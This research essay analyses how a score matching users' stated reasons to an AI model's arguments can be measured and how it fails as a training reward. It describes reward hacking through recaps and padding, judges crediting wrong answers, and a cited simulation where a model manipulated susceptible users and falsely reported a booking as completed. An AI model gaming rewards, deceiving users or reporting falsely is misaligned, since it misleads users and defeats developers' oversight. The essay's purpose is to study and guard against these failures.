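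How and when people are asked also affects the reasons they give. They gave 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs in the AI interview than in response to the written question. Tariff supporters mentioned domestic production more often when the interview came after the rating, and protecting jobs more often when it came before. A user's matching score could therefore depend on when and how the designer asks for reasons.

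### Withholding one argument

Withholding A1 from a random half of users, which can show how many citations it causes, can also show whether it changes their views. All users would rate their support for expanding nuclear power before and after the conversation, and anyone whose view had changed would explain why. The conversations would be as similar as possible apart from A1. Suppose 1,000 users took part, with these results:

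| | A1 shown | A1 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Changed their view | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Cited A1's claim, out of those who changed | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) |

The 10 users who cited the claim without seeing A1 presumably knew it already. Showing A1 made people more likely to cite the claim, and each of the 60 citations in the first group would count as a full match. But A1 didn't increase the number of people who changed their view. Someone who analyzed only the explanations would have concluded that A1 helped persuade 60 people.

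A1 could still have a small effect, because with groups of this size the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing that uncertainty to 2 points would take about 4,600 users per group. A1 might also have persuaded some people and put off just as many others.

Another possibility is that A2 took over when A1 was missing, as the drowning may have done for readers who never saw the crib passage. The designer could test this by also withholding A2, so that a quarter of users see neither argument, a quarter see only A1, a quarter see only A2, and a quarter see both. The same 40% could then have two very different explanations:

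| Share who change their view | Neither | A1 only | A2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If either argument is enough | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| If neither argument has an effect | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, A1 persuades people, but A2 can replace it. In the second row, something else changes their minds, such as the assistant's tone or the chance to think about the subject. Withholding only A1 would leave the figure at 40% in both cases.

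The opposite result is also possible. Suppose 200 of the 500 users who saw A1 changed their view, compared with 125 of those who didn't see it. A1 would then have added about 75 changes. If only 10 users cited it, at least 65 of those changes would have come from users who never mentioned it, much as most of Maier's participants never mentioned his hint.

A live assistant makes the experiment harder to run because it might bring up coal deaths even when told not to, or the user might ask about them. Dropping those conversations would bias the comparison, because users who ask about coal may be easier to persuade. The designer should keep every user in their assigned group, measure how often A1 appeared anyway with the matching scorer, and report that figure. These conversations would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

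Costello and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind, using a version without facts or reasoning. Its smaller effect suggests that evidence and argument matter as a whole, but doesn't show which fact persuaded whom. The narrower experiment would give an average effect for A1, but couldn't show what changed a particular user's mind, because each user can have the conversation for the first time only once.

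### When the truest explanation scores zero

The user who gives OUTSIDE writes, "My sister works at such a plant and is not worried." Perhaps they had always discounted their sister's opinion, and the conversation led them to take it seriously. They might have changed their mind without A1, A2 or A3, as long as something made them think about the plant where she works. OUTSIDE would then be the most accurate of the five explanations, though its match would still correctly be 0.

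The user may also have made up the explanation about their sister afterwards without realising it. Most people would accept a relative's experience as a good reason to feel safe, so users might name it whether or not it had an effect. The withheld-argument experiment can't test this, because the designer controls what the assistant says but not what the user remembers about their family. If the user had mentioned their sister's confidence before the conversation, when they still thought nuclear power was too dangerous, her opinion alone couldn't explain the change. Something else must at least have made them give it more weight.

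## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

A scorer that is accurate on ordinary conversations can become inaccurate once a developer trains an assistant to raise the score. In ordinary conversations, the scorer's mistakes are scattered, with some users scored too high and others too low. Training makes whatever earned a high score more common, including whatever the scorer rated too high by mistake.

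A matching score is also a weak reward because the assistant writes most of the transcript that the user's stated reasons are checked against. The assistant can therefore increase its reward by making its arguments easier to repeat, without persuading any more users.

### A recap worth 80% more reward

Suppose the reward equals the matching score when a user reports a change of view, and is 0 otherwise. Then

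expected reward = share of users who change their view × average match among those users

In the nuclear example, suppose 40% of users change their view and their average match is 0.5, because some write vaguely and others give reasons like OUTSIDE. The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Now suppose the assistant makes the same arguments but ends every conversation with a recap. The same 40% change their view, but most of them repeat the recap, which raises their average match to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.36.

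The table adds two more invented policies, or ways of responding:

| Policy | Users who change their view | Average match | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Original arguments and a recap | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Better arguments, no recap | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Worse arguments and a recap | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Better arguments persuade 50% more users but earn less reward than the recap does. They would have to persuade 72% of users to match the recap's reward. An assistant that used a recap would earn more than the original even if it persuaded only 23% of users. A shift-point cut-off wouldn't help, because the recap restates arguments that the assistant made before the user conceded.

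A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), would pick this up quickly. The model responds to the same prompt several times, and the method compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four conversations all end in a change of view, two with a recap (scoring 0.9 each) and two without (0.5 each). The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Because all four users changed their view, only the recaps account for the difference in scores, and the assistant learns only to add recaps.

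A recap is harmless in itself and may help users remember what they heard, but the developer would be wrong to take the higher reward as a sign of better persuasion.

Further training could reward worse habits. A2, the claim about a year's waste, is easy to repeat partly because it is too broad. Users would garble a more accurate version more often and lose credit, while the assistant isn't penalized for making the simpler claim. The assistant could also mention every consideration a user might cite, including relatives who work at power plants, because the formula keeps the best match for each reason.

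### What happened when models trained on approval and on judges

In a 2024 simulation, Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from users, only 2% of whom would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated the other 98% properly. Its results on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change. An average matching score could hide a similar pattern, such as an assistant that suggests reasons only to users who are likely to accept them.

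More recent experiments use a judge's grades as the reward instead of users' approval. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A judge decided which items on a checklist each answer satisfied, and the weighted share of satisfied items became the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

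GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper of the two training judges, looked usable before training because it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of checklist items for an untrained model's medical answers. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Of the items the judge had just begun to credit, all three panel members rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. For science questions, this share rose from 63% to 75%.

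The other judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed with the panel on 92% of medical items before training. The panel rejected only 15–21% of its new medical credits, with no upward trend. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a useful warning sign, but it understates the danger. The two judges differed by nine percentage points in agreement before training, but by more than 40 points in the share of new credits they wrongly awarded.

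About a fifth of the wrong credits went to answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the precise claim. Almost as many went to answers that never stated the claim but from which the judge inferred it. A judge of explanations would make the same errors if it gave full credit for "the point about waste" or "coal deaths, mainly".

The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the medical checklists, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it judged quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. A matching score is even more one-sided, because it rewards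 the assistant for arguments that users repeat and never penalizes false or repetitive ones.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the outside judge. On a medical benchmark, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the outside judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

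A training judge that always scored answers too high by the same amount could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not why one rises while the other falls. The researchers acknowledge that the outside judge could still be making errors that grow as the answers change. Their study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues aren't fully independent evidence, because both come from the company Scale AI and share an author and a weak judge.

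Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a university-led group, reported a similar result in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with deliberately biased judges, and in six of eight settings the rewarded score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell.

In all three studies, the model wrote the text that the judge graded. With a matching reward, the user writes the explanation and the assistant influences it only indirectly, which might slow the problem down. But a matching reward also lets the assistant write the list of arguments that the scorer looks for, whereas the checklists in these studies were fixed in advance. None of the studies used a matching reward, so they can't show which difference matters more.

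### Feedback to human tutors

People may respond to a measure differently from these models. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* reports a randomized trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors, most of them high school students. They taught small online groups preparing for the maths part of the SAT, a US college admission test. A third of the tutors received no feedback. Software analysed recordings of the other tutors' sessions and gave them feedback on how to draw out learners' ideas, build on them (uptake) and prompt learners to explain their reasoning.

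Tutors in the feedback groups drew out learners' ideas 8% more often than tutors in the control group, and their uptake was 9% higher. Their learners expressed reasoning 15% more often, about 1.9 times an hour instead of 1.6. Neither tutors nor learners saw the measure of learners' reasoning.

This is encouraging, because tutors can't deliberately inflate a number they don't see. But the increase in reasoning was to be expected, since the feedback included instructions to prompt for it. Practice test results, attendance and learners' ratings of the sessions didn't change. The trial found no sign that people learned more, which is important if uptake matters because it helps them learn. However, the trial lasted only four weeks, and the practice tests varied from session to session.

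The tutors also never saw a score for uptake. The feedback included moments from their sessions that the uptake model had helped select, but 13 of the 17 tutors interviewed had never acted on these. They made more use of concrete advice. Three began asking "What questions do you have?" instead of "Any questions?", as the feedback had suggested. The feedback did show tutors their share of the talking, but this stayed at about 90%. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving people specific advice than for showing them a measure.

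A model trained on the score is in a very different position from the tutors. The tutors received feedback on at most six sessions and typically spent two to five minutes reading it. They were unpaid, presumably wanted their learners to do well, and could ignore advice that seemed silly. Yang and colleagues' training run lasted 600 steps, with 16 attempts at each prompt, and each update depended on the judge's grades, whether or not those grades reflected what the developer wanted. Tutors might behave more like the model if their pay depended on an uptake score, because repeating every learner's sentence back to them would be an easy way to earn more.

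### When a language model plays the user

Training takes a very large number of conversations, so developers often have a language model play the user. That model would also write the user's explanation. It can have the whole transcript in its context and tends to write complete, orderly sentences, so its explanations might match the transcript unusually well.

An experiment with a picture game supports this worry. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other and compared them with pairs of people. The people gradually settled on short shared names, such as "the dinosaur". The GPT-5 agents gave long descriptions from the first round, and the two partners' wording overlapped almost completely.

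The researchers then paired descriptions from agents that had never played together, much like a shuffled-transcript control. The GPT-5 agents' descriptions overlapped just as much as those of real partners, while people's descriptions overlapped clearly less. If simulated explanations follow the same pattern, they will match a transcript mainly because similar models wrote both. The game involved naming shapes, not changing opinions, and the study tested only one model, so a developer should run the control on simulated explanations before relying on them.

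However, high overlap doesn't always mean a model is copying. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares models' replies with what people said at the same point in a conversation. The models' sentence structures overlapped more with the previous turn than people's did, but the models were no more likely to reuse a construction because it had just come up.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) finds that people adapt their style to a language model about as much as they do to another person. Echo rates on r/ChangeMyView may therefore be a better guide to how real users write than simulated explanations are.

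Simulated users can also be too talkative and too agreeable. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a standard simulator wrote 54.6 words per turn, one built to resemble people more closely wrote 11.4, and people wrote 9.2. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found similar turn lengths for people and simulators, but 39.2% of simulated turns contained polite expressions such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of human turns. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An assistant trained with such users may be rewarded too much, both for changing their views and for the reasons they give.

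The simulated user's change of view may also be unrealistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that real users push back more when an assistant challenges their position, while the study's main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether the assistant disagreed with it, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Three other simulators were closer to real users. In the nuclear example, a simulated sceptic whose underlying model already contains the figures on coal deaths might concede as soon as the assistant gives A1, then explain A1 perfectly. Neither would reveal much about how a real sceptic would react.

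In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model told to role-play a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. A developer could use a similar simulator for a matching reward, but would also need to train it on real explanations of why people changed their views, because ordinary chat messages contain few of them.

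### Asking for the explanation later

If users explain their change of view a week after the conversation, they can't simply copy a recap that is still on the screen. The nearest evidence on delay comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained assistants to advise simulated shoppers. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their ratings rose during training, but their purchases got worse because the assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the advice, both their ratings and the value of what they bought rose.

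The benefit in that study came from information about the outcome rather than the passage of time. A week after a conversation about nuclear power, a user has probably seen nothing new that would show whether A1 was a good reason. They will also have forgotten some of their honest reasons, or who gave them.

Delay would lower the scores for both policies, so the developer should check whether it narrows the gap between them. Suppose the average match falls from 0.5 to 0.3 without a recap and from 0.9 to 0.4 with one. The expected rewards would then be 0.12 and 0.16. The recap would still increase the reward, but by 33% instead of 80%. Further training might restore some of the lost advantage by making recaps more memorable.

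### Hiding the recap

If the scorer recognises paraphrases, hiding the recap from it does little to lower the score of a user who copies the recap, because the copied text still matches the original arguments. Measuring word overlap with the original arguments would lower that user's score, but it would also lower the scores of users who honestly paraphrase the arguments.

Hiding the recap from the user works better at first. If the program ends the conversation before the assistant's last message, the average match should return to about 0.5. But the assistant could learn to summarise its case in every message instead, and the program can't hide all those summaries without hiding the arguments too.

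None of the training studies above tested either version. A developer could at least measure the problem by removing the last message in a random half of conversations. The difference in average match between the two halves would show how much of the score depends on the closing message.

### Asking the user to apply the reason

Applying a reason to a new case requires more than repeating it. A developer could ask someone who cites A1 what that reason implies about a hypothetical new kind of power plant that kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. A user who understands the comparison should say that it is more dangerous than coal, while someone who remembers only that coal is bad might welcome the new plant.

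The tutoring trial is a good reason to use a separate test of this kind, because measures of the conversation improved in the trial but results on practice problems didn't. But the user's answer shows only that they understand A1, not that A1 changed their mind.

If these answers were used as a reward, the assistant could rehearse likely questions with the user, so the developer would have to keep writing new ones. A language model would probably grade the answers, with the same weaknesses as any other judge. A simulated user could also answer correctly without having learned anything from the conversation, so the developer should put the same questions to simulated users who haven't seen it. The training studies above don't include a test like this.

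### Keeping a second scorer out of training

The strongest evidence supports using a second scorer, at least for detecting when training has started to go wrong. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the outside judge's score peaked after 240 of 600 steps, while nothing in the training judge's score indicated that training should stop. The outside judge cost about 20 times as much to run, but the researchers needed it only once every 20 steps. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on an external benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

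However, a second, independent matching scorer wouldn't detect the recap, because users who repeat it do match the transcript and would again score about 0.9. Similarly, the panel in the Mahmoud study favoured the trained model when using the checklists, and reversed its preference only when asked a different question. For explanations, the outside check could be the user's rating of their own view a week later, or an experiment that withholds one argument from a random half of users.

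The developer also has to use the outside check sparingly. If they train many versions and always keep the one with the best outside score, they also select for that score's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random part of each checklist when computing the reward at each training step. With about half of the items left out, the average outside score for science late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% for the full checklist. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full checklist. A developer could similarly ignore a random half of the assistant's arguments when computing the match. But this wouldn't remove the incentive to recap, because recapping every argument makes each one easier for the user to repeat, whichever ones the scorer counts.

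### Using the score only as a filter

A developer could give the same reward for every reported change of view and use the matching score only to discard conversations that score below a minimum, such as 0.4. Raising a conversation's score from 0.5 to 0.9 would then not increase the reward.

This works only if individual scores are spread out between 0 and 1. A user who gives one reason will usually score close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 may mean that half of these users pass the filter and half fail. If a recap raises the share who pass to 90%, the expected reward rises from 0.20 to 0.36, the same increase as without the filter.

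Williams and colleagues tested a different kind of filter, in which GPT-4o-mini discarded conversations with harmful responses before the model trained on them. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In one simulation, the assistant couldn't book a user's ticket because the booking system failed. Without a filter, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped this lie, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. A filter on users' explanations could have a similar effect. If it discarded conversations in which users only write "you're right", the assistant might learn to give users a sentence to write instead.
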